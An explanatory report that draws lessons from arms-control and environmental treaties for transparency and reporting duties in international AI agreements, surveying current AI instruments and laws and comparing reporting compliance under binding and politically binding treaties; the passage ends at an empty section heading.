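# Transparency obligations and binding commitments in international AI agreements: lessons from arms control and environmental treaties

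## What transparency obligations are

A transparency obligation is a duty to give other governments, an international body or the public specified information about one's own activities. Treaties on weapons and the environment contain many such duties. Parties to the Montreal Protocol report each year how much of each ozone-destroying chemical they produce, import and export. Under a series of nuclear arms treaties, the United States and Russia told each other how many missiles they had and where they kept them. Governments and researchers now discuss similar duties for artificial intelligence (AI), which would require states to disclose facts about the development and use of the most capable systems. Most of the designs come from older treaties because international work on AI had, by 2024, concentrated on defining risks and setting voluntary standards (Wasil, Barnett et al., *Governing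 dual-use technologies*, 2024).

### The treaties that recur

New START, in force between the United States and Russia from 2011 to February 2026, capped each side's deployed strategic warheads at 1,550 and provided for data exchanges, notifications and inspections. The Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces (INF) Treaty of 1987 committed the United States and the Soviet Union to destroy all their ground-launched missiles with ranges between 500 and 5,500 kilometres, but collapsed in 2019 after each side accused the other of violations. The nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty (NPT), in force since 1970, obliges states without nuclear weapons to place all their peaceful nuclear material under safeguards, a system of accounts, inspections, seals and cameras run by the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA). The Comprehensive Nuclear-Test-Ban Treaty (CTBT) of 1996 would ban all nuclear explosions.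 It has never entered into force, but its worldwide network of sensors already works. *Negotiating Nuclear Verification* (Mayhew, Bernstein and colleagues, 2026) describes how verification grew more intrusive, though unevenly, over half a century of such agreements, from satellites and other remote sensors to layered systems with inspectors on the ground.

The Chemical Weapons Convention (CWC), in force since 1997, bans chemical weapons in 193 member states and authorizes the Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons (OPCW) to inspect those states. The Biological Weapons Convention (BWC) of 1972 bans biological weapons but has no formal inspection process, so its parties rely on consultation and confidence-building measures, which are exchanges of information meant to reduce suspicion. Usually no one checks whether this information is accurate.

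The 1987 Montreal Protocol requires its parties to phase out chemicals that damage the ozone layer. The 2015 Paris Agreement requires its parties to set national climate targets and report on their emissions and progress.

### Legal form

A treaty is a written agreement between states under international law. It may be called a convention, agreement, pact or protocol, and the choice of title normally has no overriding legal effect, according to the United Nations Treaty Collection's *Treaty Reference Guide*. A protocol is usually a treaty that builds on an earlier one. Environmental negotiators often begin with a framework convention, which contains general aims and institutions, and add specific duties later by protocol. The Montreal Protocol built on the 1985 Vienna Convention on the ozone layer in this way, and according to *Introduction to Multilateral Environmental Agreements (MEAs)*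 (2025), the Paris Agreement has the same relationship to the 1992 UN Framework Convention on Climate Change (UNFCCC).

Signing a treaty seldom binds a state to the whole text. A state that has signed must refrain from acts that would defeat the treaty's purpose, but its full duties begin only with ratification, the formal act by which it consents to them. Ratification often requires a vote in parliament. The treaty enters into force when enough states have ratified it, and some treaties require particular states to be among them. The CTBT requires ratification by 44 named states, several of which have not ratified, so no state can yet demand an on-site inspection under it. A state or regional body that has accepted a treaty is a party to it.

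Treaties with many parties need institutions. The conference of the parties is the meeting where they all make decisions and review how the treaty is working. The UNFCCC's conference meets every year unless the parties decide otherwise. The secretariat is the permanent staff that provides logistical and technical support during and between meetings. In most environmental treaties, it also receives the parties' reports. Treaties between two states usually have only a joint commission of diplomats and technical experts.

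Governments also make commitments that they do not intend as law. Diplomats call these politically binding. Breaking one can damage a government's reputation and others' trust in it, but does not breach a treaty. The two kinds can be difficult to tell apart, and the International Law Commission, a UN body of legal experts, is drafting guidance on how to do so. *Non-Legally Binding International Agreements* (Fife, 2026) presented the Commission's first draft conclusions, under which a commitment's status depends on the participants' shared intention. A clause disclaiming legal force is normally enough to show that they did not intend to be legally bound, though other provisions, such as one on settling disputes, can contradict it. An agreement can also be binding even if it is not called a treaty. In 2017, the International Court of Justice held that a memorandum of understanding between Somalia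 and Kenya was a binding treaty.

States sometimes keep promises that have no legal force. The United States never ratified SALT II, a 1979 treaty limiting long-range nuclear weapons, but it and the Soviet Union each undertook to observe the treaty as long as the other did, and both did so until the mid-1980s. No legally binding limit has applied to the American and Russian nuclear arsenals since New START expired on 5 February 2026, according to the Arms Control Association's *The End of New START and What's Next?* (2026). In September 2025, Russia had offered to abide by the treaty's limits for a year while the two governments negotiated a successor, as PBS reported in *Russia says it regrets expiration of last nuclear arms treaty*. Such a pledge gives the other side no right to data or inspections. Whether legal force also leads to fuller and more punctual reports is a separate, empirical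 question.

### Reporting, notification, monitoring and verification

People often use the terms for transparency obligations loosely, but the differences affect what a treaty can achieve. Parties to a treaty usually report through declarations, which are periodic statements of holdings, sites, activities or quantities in an agreed format. A notification covers a single event, such as the movement of a missile or a large military exercise, and is due within a set time before or after it. In the first eleven months of New START, the United States and Russia exchanged more than 1,700 notifications and conducted 33 inspections, according to *Monitoring and Verification in Arms Control*, a 2011 Congressional Research Service briefing for the US Congress.

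Declarations and notifications come from the state that owes the duty. Monitoring is the collection of information about what that state is doing. Other states can monitor it with their own satellites, sensors and other remote methods, which are called national technical means. In on-site inspections, foreign or international inspectors visit to check a declaration or investigate a suspicion.

Verification is the further step of judging whether a party is keeping its commitments. The Arms Control Association's *Witness for the Prosecution* describes this judgement as political. The Congressional Research Service agrees, explaining that monitoring data nearly always contain gaps, so political leaders must decide whether an ambiguous activity is a violation and whether it is serious.

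Even extensive monitoring may not be enough to verify a treaty if the parties haven't agreed on what counts toward its limits. The Moscow Treaty of 2002 committed the United States and Russia to have no more than 2,200 deployed strategic warheads each by the end of 2012. Satellites and inspectors were collecting a great deal of data at the time under START I, an older treaty. But the Moscow Treaty did not define which warheads counted. Each government declared its total using its own method, and the Congressional Research Service concluded that neither could confirm the other's figure. Transparency therefore depends partly on agreed definitions. These may be among the harder parts of an AI agreement to write, since even what counts as a single "model" is debatable.

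### What transparency is for

In arms control, the reader of a declaration is usually a rival. A government that destroys missiles wants grounds for believing that the other side is doing the same, and an honest government wants to show that its own declarations are true. This reassurance can build over time. By 2010 the United States had been counting Russian missiles for 15 years and worried far less about hidden stocks. That is one reason New START's negotiators could agree to a simpler and cheaper system than START I had.

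Transparency also deters cheating, and can do so even when detection is far from certain. *Coming to Terms with Security* (2003), a handbook from the UN research institute UNIDIR and the London research centre VERTIC, explains that a government planning a violation cannot know whether or when others will find out. Hiding the activity also costs money. American officials in the 1970s therefore asked whether they would detect a militarily significant violation early enough to respond. In the 1980s the Reagan administration announced a stricter test that covered minor violations too, because it considered tolerating them politically damaging. In Senate testimony, however, the two standards sounded much alike. The parties to an AI agreement would likewise need to decide how large an undeclared project could be before failing to detect it would matter.

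Environmental treaties put more weight on finding states that need help and on informing the public. A country may file a poor emissions inventory because it has too few people to compile one, and a missing report can show the other parties where money and expertise should go. Under the Paris Agreement, developing countries should report what support they need and have received. According to the UNFCCC's *Conference of the Parties (COP)*, the conference uses the inventories to assess the effects of the parties' actions and their progress towards the convention's objective. The inventories are public, so scientists, journalists and campaigners can use them for their own purposes.

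The difference is one of emphasis, since arms control has public reporting too. The most notable example is the Landmine Monitor, a network of non-governmental researchers who publish a yearly account of how states are complying with the ban on anti-personnel mines. But what must be disclosed depends partly on who the report is for. Figures on a rival's military systems may have to stay confidential between governments, while safety information about a product that millions of people use is clearly of public interest. AI raises both kinds of concern, and a single reporting form is unlikely to serve them equally well.

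### How AI is made, and who holds the information

Developers make large AI models in data centres, buildings that house thousands of specialised chips, or hundreds of thousands in the largest cases. The chips' work is called compute, and engineers count it in operations, which are single steps of arithmetic. During training, the chips run the model over huge amounts of text, images and other data while an algorithm repeatedly adjusts the numbers inside the model, called weights, to improve its output. A training run is the computation that produces a model or a new version of it, and a big one can last for months. Further training then teaches the model to follow instructions, use software tools or refuse certain requests. The finished weights are a computer file that anyone with a copy and enough chips can run. Deployment means putting the model to use, which the developer may do by offering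 it as an online service, using it for internal work or publishing the weights for others to download. A frontier model is one of the most capable at a given time.

Large-scale training has attracted the most attention from people designing treaties. Baker (2023), in *Nuclear Arms Control Verification and Lessons for AI Treaties*, considered only training that needs very large numbers of specialised chips, judging that verification would be comparatively tractable there. These chips are physical objects kept in known kinds of building, so they are easier to keep track of than software.

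Companies hold nearly all the relevant information. The developer has the training records, weights, safety test results and incident reports. The data centre's owner, often a different firm, knows who used which chips and for how long, and the chip manufacturer knows whom it supplied. A government may know very little of this unless its own law requires companies to disclose it. Because treaties bind states, an international duty to report on AI has to be applied to companies through national law. States can use the time before ratification to pass the necessary legislation.

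The chemical industry is a useful precedent. Under the CWC, each party must designate a national authority, an office that carries out the state's treaty duties and deals with the OPCW. Chemical companies had feared bad publicity, disruption and the loss of commercial secrets to inspectors, but UNIDIR and VERTIC reported in 2003 that these fears had not come true and that a company could even advertise a successful inspection. The comparison with AI is limited because most of a leading developer's value may be in model weights that fit on a few storage drives.

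### One duty from start to finish

The Congressional Research Service divides a verification regime into treaty language, monitoring, analysis, evaluation and resolution. A reporting duty on AI would follow a similar sequence of five stages: declare, notify, check, review and respond. For example, a treaty might require each party to disclose every training run on its territory that uses more than 10²⁵ operations.

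The parties would first have to declare training runs above the treaty's compute threshold. Each party would pass a law requiring companies to register these runs with a national authority. Once a year, the authority would send the treaty's secretariat a list of the runs, with the developer, data centre, dates and amount of compute for each. But a company could start a run in February, finish in May and release the model in June, all before the next declaration was due. The treaty would therefore also require parties to notify the secretariat before each run begins, perhaps 30 days ahead, and to also notify it if a smaller run grows past the threshold.

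Inspectors would have to check that the declared runs are described correctly and, which is much harder, that the list is complete. To check the descriptions, they could compare the declared compute with the number of chips on site, the electricity bill and the logs. They would work under managed access, a set of rules that lets the host shield unrelated secrets. To check completeness, they would have to look for undeclared chips and data centres. Nuclear safeguards had in practice concentrated on the material and sites that states declared, a weakness exposed in 1991 by the discovery of Iraq's secret weapons programme.

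Suppose the checks find that a company trained a model with 9 × 10²⁴ operations, stopped, and two months later trained it further with another 4 × 10²⁴. Neither run reaches the threshold, but together they total 1.3 × 10²⁵, and the national authority declared nothing. At the review stage, technical staff in the secretariat would establish the facts and ask the authority for an explanation, and the parties would then decide whether the treaty counts the two runs as one. If its drafters left "training run" undefined, the parties would have good data but no agreed way to judge them, as under the Moscow Treaty.

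The response should depend on the cause. If the authority misread an unclear rule, a corrected declaration and a clearer rule may be enough. If it lacks engineers who can audit a company's figures, the other parties can provide training or lend staff. If a government knowingly helped to hide the run, the remaining parties might suspend its privileges, take countermeasures or eventually leave the treaty. The INF Treaty's joint commission never resolved the accusations that ended the treaty. Mayhew and colleagues conclude from this that parties should raise concerns early and, where possible, in confidence, because both governments tend to find it hard to change their positions once an accusation is public.

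## What current AI agreements and laws require to be disclosed

As of December 2026, no AI treaty in force requires governments to tell each other about training runs, compute or incidents. The international instruments are either voluntary or not yet in force. The most detailed duties come from domestic laws, which require companies to disclose information to regulators in places where they operate or sell. The table lists the main international instruments, followed by the laws of the European Union (EU), two American states and China.

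| Instrument | Who discloses | What | To whom, and when | Who checks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Council of Europe convention on AI (not in force) | Governments that ratify it | Steps taken to apply the convention | The conference of the parties, within two years of joining and periodically after that | The conference, and each party's own oversight body |
| G7 Hiroshima reporting framework (voluntary) | Any organisation that chooses to | Answers about how it manages AI risks | The public, ideally every year | Nobody |
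| Seoul commitments (voluntary) | 20 companies | A safety framework | The public, by February 2025 | Nobody |
| UN scientific panel and Global Dialogue | Nobody has to | Nothing compulsory | Not applicable | Not applicable |
| EU AI Act | Providers of general-purpose models on the EU market | Technical file and training-data summary; for the largest models, also a notice to the regulator and serious incidents | The EU's AI Office and partly the public; on request, at release or after an incident | The AI Office |
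| California's SB 53 | Developers of models above 10²⁶ operations, with more duties for the richest | Safety framework, a report on each new model, incidents, risks from internal use | The public and a state office; at release, quarterly, or within 15 days of discovering an incident | The state attorney general can sue |
| New York's RAISE Act (from January 2027) | Large frontier developers | Safety framework and incidents | The public and a state office; incidents within 72 hours | A new state office and the attorney general |
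| China's filing and labelling rules | Providers of AI services to the Chinese public | Algorithm details, a security assessment, labels on AI output | The internet regulator, around launch; users, through the labels | The internet regulator |

### The Council of Europe convention

The Council of Europe is a human rights organisation of 46 states, separate from the EU. In September 2024 it opened for signature a Framework Convention on AI and human rights, democracy and the rule of law, the first legally binding treaty on AI. Article 8 requires each party to have adequate rules on the transparency and oversight of AI systems, including ways to identify AI-generated content. Under Article 16, parties must also have measures to assess, reduce and document the risks that AI systems pose to human rights, democracy and the rule of law.

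All of this information can stay inside the country. Article 24 requires the only regular report to other governments, in which each party describes what it has done to apply the convention to public authorities and private companies. A government could probably meet that duty by summarising its laws, without naming any AI models. But the conference of the parties will decide the report's format and could ask for more.

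The convention has wide exemptions. It does not cover national defence, and parties need not apply it to activities that protect their national security. It also exempts research and development on systems not yet available for use, unless testing could interfere with human rights, democracy or the rule of law. A frontier model would therefore be largely outside the convention during training.

Parties also have some choice in how they treat private companies. According to the Dutch Treaty Database's *Council of Europe Framework Convention on Artificial Intelligence*, Norway will apply the convention's principles and obligations directly to companies, Ukraine will take "other appropriate measures", and the EU will rely on its AI Act.

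By late October 2026 the database listed 21 signatures, including those of the United States, the United Kingdom and Japan, but only one ratification, by the EU on 15 May 2026. China has not signed. The convention needs five ratifications, at least three of them from member states of the Council of Europe, and takes effect on the first day of the month following a three-month wait once this requirement is met. At least four more ratifications are needed, including at least three from member states, since the EU is not one. If the last of them came on 15 December 2026, the convention would take effect on 1 April 2027, and its first parties would have until about April 2029 to report.

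### The Hiroshima reporting framework

The G7 agreed on a voluntary code of conduct for developers of advanced AI in 2023. Since February 2025, organisations have been able to use a questionnaire run by the Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD) to report how they follow the code.

The first version of the OECD's *Reporting framework for the Hiroshima Process International Code of Conduct* had 39 questions in seven sections, almost all with free-text answers. They covered topics such as how an organisation tests a model before it leaves development, how it restricts access to unreleased weights, and whether it has a programme for detecting insider threats. None required organisations to report the amount of compute used in training, the number of incidents or a list of models under development. Two organisations could therefore answer fully and honestly without giving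 readers a way to compare their answers.

Version 2.0 of the Hiroshima AI Process reporting framework, which the OECD (2026) launched on 28 May, may help a little. It has different questions for companies that develop models, build applications or deploy them, and invites yearly updates. It also adds multiple-choice answers, according to the guide that Japan's Ministry of Internal Affairs and Communications wrote for new participants, *広島AIプロセス「報告枠組み」参加に向けた手引き* (2026). The ministry counted 57 organisations that had pledged to use the new version.

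Fewer than half of them had done so six months later. At the end of November 2026, the OECD listed 35 reports from that year, up from 25 in 2025. Amazon, Mistral AI and SoftBank had pledged a report but had none dated 2026. Of the 25 organisations in the first round, 16 had reported again.

The rising total is a poor measure of disclosure about the most capable models. OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Microsoft have reported, but Meta and xAI have not, and neither has any Chinese developer. The total also includes organisations such as the Paris transport operator RATP and a Korean preparatory school. The OECD publishes each submission without reviewing or verifying it, and tells organisations to leave out confidential information. The framework has also lost some political attention. Tanner, Kerry and colleagues (2026) noted in *A summer of AI summits reveals a widening US-China divide* that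 the leaders' texts from the G7 summit at Évian in June 2026 did not mention the Hiroshima process.

### The Seoul commitments

At a summit in Seoul in May 2024, 16 AI companies signed the Frontier AI Safety Commitments, and four more joined later. They agreed to assess the risks of their frontier models, set thresholds above which a risk would be intolerable, and explain what they would do if a model reached one. They also agreed not to develop or deploy a model if they could not keep its risks below the thresholds. They promised to publish a safety framework containing all this before the next summit, in Paris in February 2025. They could withhold details that would increase risk or reveal sensitive commercial information, but were to share more with trusted bodies such as their home governments, as appropriate.

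Twelve of the 20 signatories had published a framework by December 2025, according to *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025) by METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models. METR's *Frontier AI Safety Policies* listed 01.AI, Inflection AI, MiniMax, Mistral AI, the Technology Innovation Institute and Zhipu AI as having none. The other two are harder to classify, because IBM had summarised its existing practices and Samsung had published a framework for AI that runs on its devices. *Frontier Safety Policies for AI Emergency Preparedness in China* (2025) counts both as having failed to deliver, along with all three Chinese signatories. Ten months after the deadline, the delivery rate was therefore 60%, or 70% if IBM and Samsung are included.

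The published frameworks also varied in substance. Every signatory had promised not to develop a model whose risks it could not contain, but METR found conditions for halting development in only eight of the 12 documents. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (Stelling, Murray et al., 2025) scored 12 frameworks against 65 criteria drawn partly from older safety-critical industries. Scores were low, and much of the frameworks' wording was too vague for an outsider to tell whether a company had kept its commitments.

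The Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index Summer 2026* (2026), a scorecard from a group that campaigns on AI risk, reports that companies later wrote fuller frameworks as legal deadlines in the United States and the EU approached. Some frameworks still lacked numerical thresholds and truly independent audits. The timing suggests that the prospect of legal duties contributed to the improvement, though competition and more capable models may have contributed too.

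### The UN panel and dialogue

The United Nations can collect evidence about AI but cannot require governments or companies to provide it. In August 2025 the General Assembly created a 40-member scientific panel and an annual Global Dialogue on AI Governance. The UN General Assembly's *Terms of reference and modalities* (2025) limits both to non-military AI. The panel synthesises existing research and publishes one report a year, which must be relevant to policy without prescribing it. The resolution's strictest disclosure rule requires panel members to declare their conflicts of interest.

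The panel published a preliminary report on 1 July 2026, and its first comprehensive report is due in 2027, according to the United Nations (2026). CADE's *UN Global Dialogue on AI Governance Co-Chairs’ Summary finally published* records that delegations from 163 countries attended the first dialogue in Geneva that month. A second session will take place in New York in May 2027, after which the General Assembly can decide whether to continue.

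This work could still be useful for a treaty. Tanner and colleagues report the panel's finding that the United States has about 75% of the computing power in the world's 500 largest AI supercomputers, and China about 15%. If those shares are roughly right, an agreement between the two governments could cover most of the largest machines. But the panel relies on what researchers can find out, so it may be able to report little about a facility its owner keeps secret.

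### Domestic disclosure laws

The EU's AI Act imposes the most extensive disclosure duties. Any company that offers a general-purpose model on the EU market must publish a summary of its training data and keep a technical file, which includes the compute used in training. The European Commission's AI Office can ask to see the file. The company must also give technical information to businesses that build products on the model.

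More duties apply if the model poses what the Act calls systemic risk, which is presumed when cumulative training compute exceeds 10²⁵ operations. The developer must notify the Commission within two weeks of the model meeting this condition, or of learning that it will. The developer must also test the model, reduce the risks and report serious incidents. Because the threshold applies to cumulative compute, the company in the earlier example, which split 1.3 × 10²⁵ operations between two runs, would still have to notify the Commission.

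Companies can use a code of practice published in July 2025 to show that they comply with the Act. Those that sign its safety chapter send the AI Office a safety framework and a report on each covered model. The framework must define measurable tiers for each systemic risk, including at least one that the model has not reached, according to the extracts in METR. Signing is optional, and Meta declined in 2025, but the Act still applies to companies that do not sign.

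These duties began in August 2025, and the Commission gained the power to enforce them a year later (Euronews, *EU rules on AI models become enforceable. What's going to change?*, 2026). It can demand documents, evaluate models and fine a company up to 3% of its worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. Models on the market before August 2025 have until August 2027 to comply. The EU has delayed the AI Act's rules on high-risk uses by 16 months, but not the duties on general-purpose models.

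California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, covers developers that have trained a model using more than 10²⁶ operations, counting any later fine-tuning. They must publish a report when they release a new frontier model and tell the state's Office of Emergency Services about critical safety incidents within 15 days of discovering them. Developers with annual revenue above $500 million must also publish a safety framework and follow it. A false or misleading statement about that framework can lead to a penalty of up to $1 million.

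SB 53 also covers models that the public can't use. Large developers must send the state summaries of their assessments of catastrophic risk from using their models internally, normally every three months. An international agreement would need a similar requirement, since a company could train a dangerous model and run it privately for months. However, SB 53 does not require an independent audit of the summaries.

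New York's governor signed the RAISE Act in December 2025, and later amendments brought it closer to California's law. From 1 January 2027, large frontier developers must publish their safety frameworks and report any safety incident within 72 hours of determining that it has occurred. A new office in the Department of Financial Services will oversee them and publish an annual report. The future of both state laws is uncertain, because in December 2025 President Trump ordered the Justice Department to set up a task force to challenge state AI laws in court.

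The federal government would have to make any American declaration under a treaty, but it has no comparable disclosure requirement to rely on. An executive order of June 2026 invites developers to give the government up to 30 days' access to certain frontier models before release. Tanner and colleagues point out that the arrangement is voluntary and that the order expressly rules out mandatory licensing. California may share incident reports with the federal government, but a treaty would be fragile if it depended on one state's discretion.

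In China, providers of generative AI services that could influence public opinion must carry out a security assessment and file details of their algorithms with the Cyberspace Administration, the internet regulator. Since September 2025 they have also had to label AI-generated content, both visibly and in the file's metadata. The security assessment includes numerical tests for which a 2024 technical standard sets thresholds. For example, human reviewers examine the answers to at least 1,000 test questions and must find at least 90% of them acceptable. But the standard focuses on harmful or politically forbidden content, illegal discrimination and similar matters. The duties also apply only to services offered to the public, so they don't cover a model that a company or ministry uses only internally.

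### What is missing by treaty standards

Nuclear and environmental treaties use units that every party has accepted, such as warheads or tonnes of a chemical. AI law is beginning to develop such a unit, the number of operations used in training, but the thresholds differ between laws. An American company that trains a model with 4 × 10²⁵ operations and sells access to it in Europe must notify the European Commission, but the model falls below SB 53's threshold, and Chinese rules don't apply unless the company offers it to the public in China. A treaty could adopt the lower threshold, although compute is at best a rough guide to what a model can do.

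Capability is much harder to standardise. The frameworks that METR compared in December 2025 define the danger of biological weapons differently. OpenAI's "high" threshold measures how much a model helps novices compared with the tools available in 2021, while Google DeepMind's baseline is a world without generative AI. Microsoft has separate tests for experts and for people with moderate skills. A company could therefore correctly report that its model was below its own threshold, even if the same model would be above a rival's. The code of practice requires measurable tiers but lets each company define them.

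AI agreements and laws also don't require a baseline declaration. Parties to an arms treaty typically declare their existing forces at the start, so that inspectors can compare later figures with the first set. No AI instrument requires a government to report how many advanced chips are on its territory, which data centres house them, or which large models companies have already trained. The EU's technical files will contain some of this information for models on the EU market, and would probably be the quickest place to start building a baseline.

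Outside checks on AI developers are rare. The closest example is the EU's AI Office, which can demand documents from an American developer and evaluate its models because the company does business in Europe. Signatories of the Seoul commitments have not agreed to this much scrutiny. However, the EU has this power as a market regulator, so the United States and China gain no matching right to examine European companies. The AI Office must also protect the trade secrets it receives, so an international agreement would have to give it and its counterparts elsewhere a legal basis for sharing some of that information.

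The weakest part of these disclosure arrangements is the follow-up when a report does not arrive. Domestic regulators can impose penalties, but when eight companies missed the Seoul deadline, no body was responsible for asking them why. The Hiroshima framework has no procedure for organisations that pledge a report and never submit it. Even the Council of Europe convention leaves disputes to negotiation or other peaceful means that the parties choose, and has no committee with a specific mandate to follow up missing reports. Its conference could create one when it adopts its rules of procedure. This modest step would be easier to take before the first reports fall due than after a government has failed to send one.

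## Whether binding reporting duties get better reporting

Governments submit a higher share of the reports they are legally required to submit than of those they have only promised. Reporting rates differ widely among the three treaties in the table, but legal force probably explains only part of the difference. The treaties also differ in how hard the report is to write, who pays for the work and what a government loses by not filing.

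| Treaty | Legal form of the reporting duty | How many parties had filed |
|---|---|---|
| Montreal Protocol (data for 2024) | Binding | 170 of 198 (86%) by the deadline, 194 (98%) a month later |
| Paris Agreement (first transparency reports) | Binding, with a fixed deadline for about 119 of the 194 parties | 105 of the 119 (88%) eighteen months after the deadline |
| Biological Weapons Convention (reports due in 2025) | Politically binding | 67 of 189 (35%) by the deadline, 108 (57%) five months later |

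*Decision XXXVII/8* of the Meeting of the Parties to the Montreal Protocol lists the four parties whose data had not arrived by 31 October 2025: Armenia, Comoros, Iceland, and Sao Tome and Principe. Under the decision, they remain in non-compliance until they report, and a committee will review their cases. Seventy-four parties had filed by the end of June, three months before the deadline.

By July 2026, 105 parties had met the Paris Agreement's mandatory reporting duties and 14 had not, according to the UNFCCC's *Paris Agreement Implementation and Compliance Committee* (2026). The other 75 or so parties are least developed countries and small island states, which may choose when to report. Measuring compliance against all 194 parties would give a rate of 54%, but it would wrongly count these countries as late. The mandatory reports were due at the end of 2024, and about 14 of the 105 parties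 met their duties only after October 2025, following letters and reminders from the compliance committee. Including optional reports, 140 had arrived by 18 November 2026, according to a draft of the COP 31 Presidency's *Presidency-led Party-driven cover decision* (2026).

### Binding procedure and self-chosen targets

The Paris Agreement requires countries to set climate targets and report on them, but not to achieve them. Each party must prepare a target, called a nationally determined contribution, and submit a new one every five years. It chooses the size of the target, but it must take domestic measures aimed at achieving it and regularly report its emissions and progress. Outside experts review the report, and other governments can then ask questions about it. A party breaks the agreement if it fails to submit a required report, but not if it tries and fails to meet its target.

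Negotiators had already tried binding targets. The Kyoto Protocol of 1997 set legal limits on emissions, but only for industrialised countries. The United States never ratified it, Canada withdrew while far above its limit, and China and India had no limits. In Copenhagen in 2009, governments failed to agree on a binding successor. The Obama administration then wanted a text that the president could accept without a two-thirds vote in the Senate, which binding targets would probably have required. China and India also resisted limits imposed from outside, while the EU and many small island states had wanted targets with legal force. In the final hours in Paris, the American delegation insisted on changing a "shall" to a "should" in the article on developed countries' targets.

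The compromise brought in nearly every country but made the agreement less ambitious. The COP 31 draft puts expected warming at around 2.6°C even if governments fully implement their national plans, while the agreement's goal is to stay well below 2°C.

Legal force also did not make every government submit its documents on time. New targets were due in February 2025, and the UNFCCC reports that an "overwhelming majority" of parties missed the date. The compliance committee opened 208 cases that year over missing targets and reports. About 59 were still pending in August 2026, according to C2ES, an American climate think tank. That matches the committee's July count of 45 parties without a new target and 14 without complete reports. The duty to submit a target is as binding as the duty to report, yet more governments were late with their targets. Cabinets may have taken longer over targets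 than statisticians did over reports because a new target commits a government politically for years ahead.

### The Biological Weapons Convention's voluntary reports

The BWC's confidence-building measures date from 1986, when the parties agreed to exchange information every year about their biological activities. A full report now covers research laboratories, biodefence programmes, unusual disease outbreaks, scientific publications, national laws, past weapons programmes and vaccine factories. The treaty does not mention these reports. The conference that created them described them as "politically binding", and governments still disagree about whether this obliges them to report or only encourages them to. Shearer, Potter and colleagues, in *BWC confidence-building measures*, found support for both readings in interviews with 53 experts, 38 of whom worked on or with national delegations.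 The BWC Implementation Support Unit's *How to submit* asks governments to meet the 15 April deadline "whenever possible".

Fewer than half of the parties to the Biological Weapons Convention (BWC) reported in any year before 2021, according to the BWC Implementation Support Unit's *Convention on the Prohibition of the Development, Production and Stockpiling of Bacteriological* (2025). The number rose to a record 113 in 2024. By 12 September 2025, 108 parties had already reported that year, and the unit expected a new record.

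These totals overstate how much the parties have disclosed, because a government can send just one of the forms and still be counted. Many of the experts worried about missing or false information. Some errors are unintentional, since governments define biodefence differently and key terms change in translation. But several interviewees thought that without a legal duty, states share only what they want to. No official body checks the reports or asks about gaps. The forms have also changed little since 1991, and may not cover important research in laboratories below the highest level of containment.

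A government can file its reports on time and still conceal a weapons programme. Russia told the other parties in 2025 that it had taken part every year since 1987. When the exchange began that year, the Soviet Union was running a vast secret biological weapons programme, which President Boris Yeltsin acknowledged in 1992.

Public access is also limited. Shearer and colleagues found that only 31 of the 104 reports filed in 2023 were public, which makes it harder for outside researchers to do the checking that no official body does. Governments can read all the reports, but few of their officials seem to. At a workshop in 2024, the support unit surveyed about 60 national contact points, the officials who prepare the reports. Only 7% regularly read other countries' reports, and 59% hardly or never did, according to a United Nations meeting transcript (2025). The sample was small and not random,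 but these were the people most likely to be interested.

A working group has been negotiating improvements to the convention since 2023. It can recommend legally binding measures, including on verification, but only by consensus. Earlier talks on a binding protocol stopped in 2001. By the end of the group's August 2026 session, delegates had formally or informally agreed on 93.5% of a draft report, including the whole section on confidence-building measures, according to CBW Events' *The final day of the penultimate session and some reflections* (2026). This agreement is provisional because any government can reopen a paragraph if the full report fails. Iran and Russia had raised objections in recent sessions, and Russia wanted the group to consider adding overseas military laboratories to the forms, according to CBW Events' *The Ninth Session of the BWC Working Group* (2026).

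The tenth session opened in Geneva on 7 December 2026, with five working days left before the group's mandate ran out. UN Secretary-General António Guterres warned in a video message that day that the convention provides no way to verify compliance (The Brussels Times, *UN chief warns against spread of AI-enhanced biological weapons*, 2026). Leonardo Bencini, the Italian ambassador who presided over the conference that set up the group, had said in August that the process could collapse without a deal. A deal would produce recommendations, which a review conference would still have to approve in 2027.

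### Other explanations for the gap

Reporting can improve a great deal without a change in its legal form, as it has under the BWC. Between 2020 and August 2025, the number of parties that had never filed a report fell from 62 to 35, and the number reporting on time rose from 39 to 67. Starting in 2022, the support unit held 55 training events for nearly 1,900 people from 145 parties, and in 2024 it launched a better online system. The unit's chief attributed the rise in reporting largely to this outreach, most of it funded by donors, and to growing interest among governments. He warned that the progress could reverse if the donations stopped.

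The difficulty of the report matters too. The poorest and small island states, about 75 in all, belong to both the Montreal Protocol and the Paris Agreement. Only two of them, Comoros and Sao Tome and Principe, had failed to send their ozone data by the end of October 2025. Yet only 27 had submitted a Paris report by June 2026, according to the UNFCCC's *Experience and challenges related to implementing Article 13 of the Paris Agreement* (2026). Weak administration can't be the whole explanation, since nearly all of these governments sent their ozone data. The ozone report is compulsory, while these states can choose when to submit the Paris report. But the ozone report is also much simpler. It contains quantities of listed chemicals, which many small countries only import. A Paris report needs a national greenhouse gas inventory and evidence of progress towards the climate target. Many governments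 told the UNFCCC that they relied on a few trained experts and on foreign consultants.

Donors help pay for reporting under both treaties. The Montreal Protocol has its own Multilateral Fund for developing countries, and C2ES (2025) says a capacity-building initiative secured money for every developing country's first two Paris reports. But governments described long delays in getting money from the Global Environment Facility, which finances much of this work. Lack of money is also unlikely to explain Iceland's missing ozone data.

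Trade pressure may also help the Montreal Protocol. The treaty restricts trade in the controlled chemicals with states that have not joined, which gives governments a commercial reason to join and remain in good standing. The Paris Agreement and the BWC have no equivalent.

The Convention on Biological Diversity is another reason not to overestimate how much a binding duty improves reporting. Its parties are legally required to submit national reports, but only 125 of 196 (64%) did so in time for a global review in October 2026, according to EnviroNews Nigeria's *Global Biodiversity Framework*. That share is only slightly higher than the BWC's in its record year.

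Self-selection is the hardest explanation to rule out, because governments choose the legal form. They are more likely to accept a binding duty when they expect to meet it, and to prefer soft wording when a report might expose something they want to keep secret. A defence ministry has more reason to be secretive about a laboratory for dangerous pathogens than about refrigerants, and making the BWC forms compulsory would not remove that reason.

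Legal force probably still helps in two ways. Within a country, it can justify a law that lets officials collect the information. Many BWC contact points lack the authority to require answers from other ministries or laboratories. Between countries, it makes a missing report a breach that an institution can act on. The Montreal Protocol's parties can declare a state in non-compliance, and the Paris committee can open a case, but the BWC's support unit can only send reminders and offer help. These effects suggest that a binding duty would raise the reporting rate somewhat, though the three treaties are too different to show by how much.

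### What high compliance means

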